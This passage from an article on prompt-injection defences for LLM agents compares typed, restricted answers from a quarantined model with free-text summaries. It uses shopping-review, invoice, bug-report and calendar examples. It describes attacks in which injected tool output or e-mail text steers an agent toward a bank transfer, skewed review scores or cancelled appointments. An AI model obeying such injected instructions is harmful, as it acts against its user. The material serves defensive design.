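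Text that gets through can also affect the agent after its source is gone. In one test, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the tool when the agent left the page reduced this only to 70%, because the instruction was already in the agent's history. The full system reduced it to zero by also marking everything the removed tool had returned as no longer valid.

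### Answers with a type

Willison's exception for fixed categories can extend to other restricted answers, as it does in FIDES. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows four types of answer: a whole number, a decimal number, yes or no, and a choice from a list the designer wrote. An answer can combine several of these, but the researchers limit its length because a long series of numbers could spell out text.

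One test case is a shopping agent. The quarantined model reads each product review and returns two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median of each and the number of reviews. An instruction hidden in a review could therefore change only that review's two scores. Because the agent uses medians, one dishonest review among many has little effect, but someone who can post dozens of them can still shift the medians.

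*L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports which anyone can write. A separate model reads each report and answers with one of three words, so each answer carries at most

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

This holds only if the answer's timing and any failures reveal nothing more, and if the agent doesn't open the report itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) describes another design, in which an agent collects this month's invoices for the accounts department. As Willison explains, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no. The text in a hostile file can cause that file to be sent to the accountants, but it can't affect the agent's decisions about the other files.

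The designer has to know in advance what the privileged model will need. Two numbers are enough to compare kettles, but a shopper can't learn from them that the lid tends to break. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes the related objection that the quarantined model often has to read and compress a lot of material, although the privileged model may need only one small part of it for its next decision.

### A date from an e-mail

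Suppose a plumber e-mails to confirm a visit on 14 January, and the user asks an agent to add it to their calendar. In one version, a quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns a day, a month and a year, or "no date". Conventional code then checks that the numbers form a real date within the next 90 days and creates an entry called "Plumber". In the other version, the quarantined model writes a short summary of the e-mail, and a privileged model reads the summary and creates the entry.

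| What the e-mail contains | With a typed date | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| The true date | correct entry | correct entry |
| The true date and a request to clear the driveway | correct entry, but the request is lost | correct entry with a note about the driveway |
| An instruction meant for the agent | some date, or "no date" | possibly the instruction in new words |
| A date two years away | the code rejects it | probably a wrong entry |
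| A false date next week | wrong entry | wrong entry |

The typed version has 91 possible answers, so the e-mail can convey about 6.5 bits, and none of the answers can make the agent forward the user's mail. A summary, however, can contain a whole new instruction. The quarantined model may copy one from the e-mail either because the e-mail has manipulated the model or just because an accurate summary would include the instruction.

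A typed design can also preserve the request about the driveway. Jacob and colleagues built a calendar agent that turns an e-mail thread into a list of fixed time slots and puts the meeting description in a variable that the privileged model can't read. The software copies the description into the calendar entry for the user to see. But if another agent reads the calendar later, the description enters that agent's context, so the calendar would have to record that it came from a stranger.

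Neither version stops the false date. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks they try to prevent, because it doesn't change the agent's task. That is a reasonable definition of prompt injection, but the user still misses the plumber's visit. OpenSSH's monitor can check a password against its own records, but the calendar agent can check the date only by asking the user or looking up the booking somewhere else.

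The harm depends on what the software does with the date. If it only creates a calendar entry, the worst result is a wasted morning. But if the user also asked the agent to cancel anything that clashes with the visit, whoever wrote the e-mail can choose which day's appointments the agent cancels, even though the date is valid and the user approved the plan. This is a small example of branch steering. The designer could let the agent create an entry from an unconfirmed date, since an entry is easy to correct, but have it show the user the date and the affected appointments before it cancels any of them.
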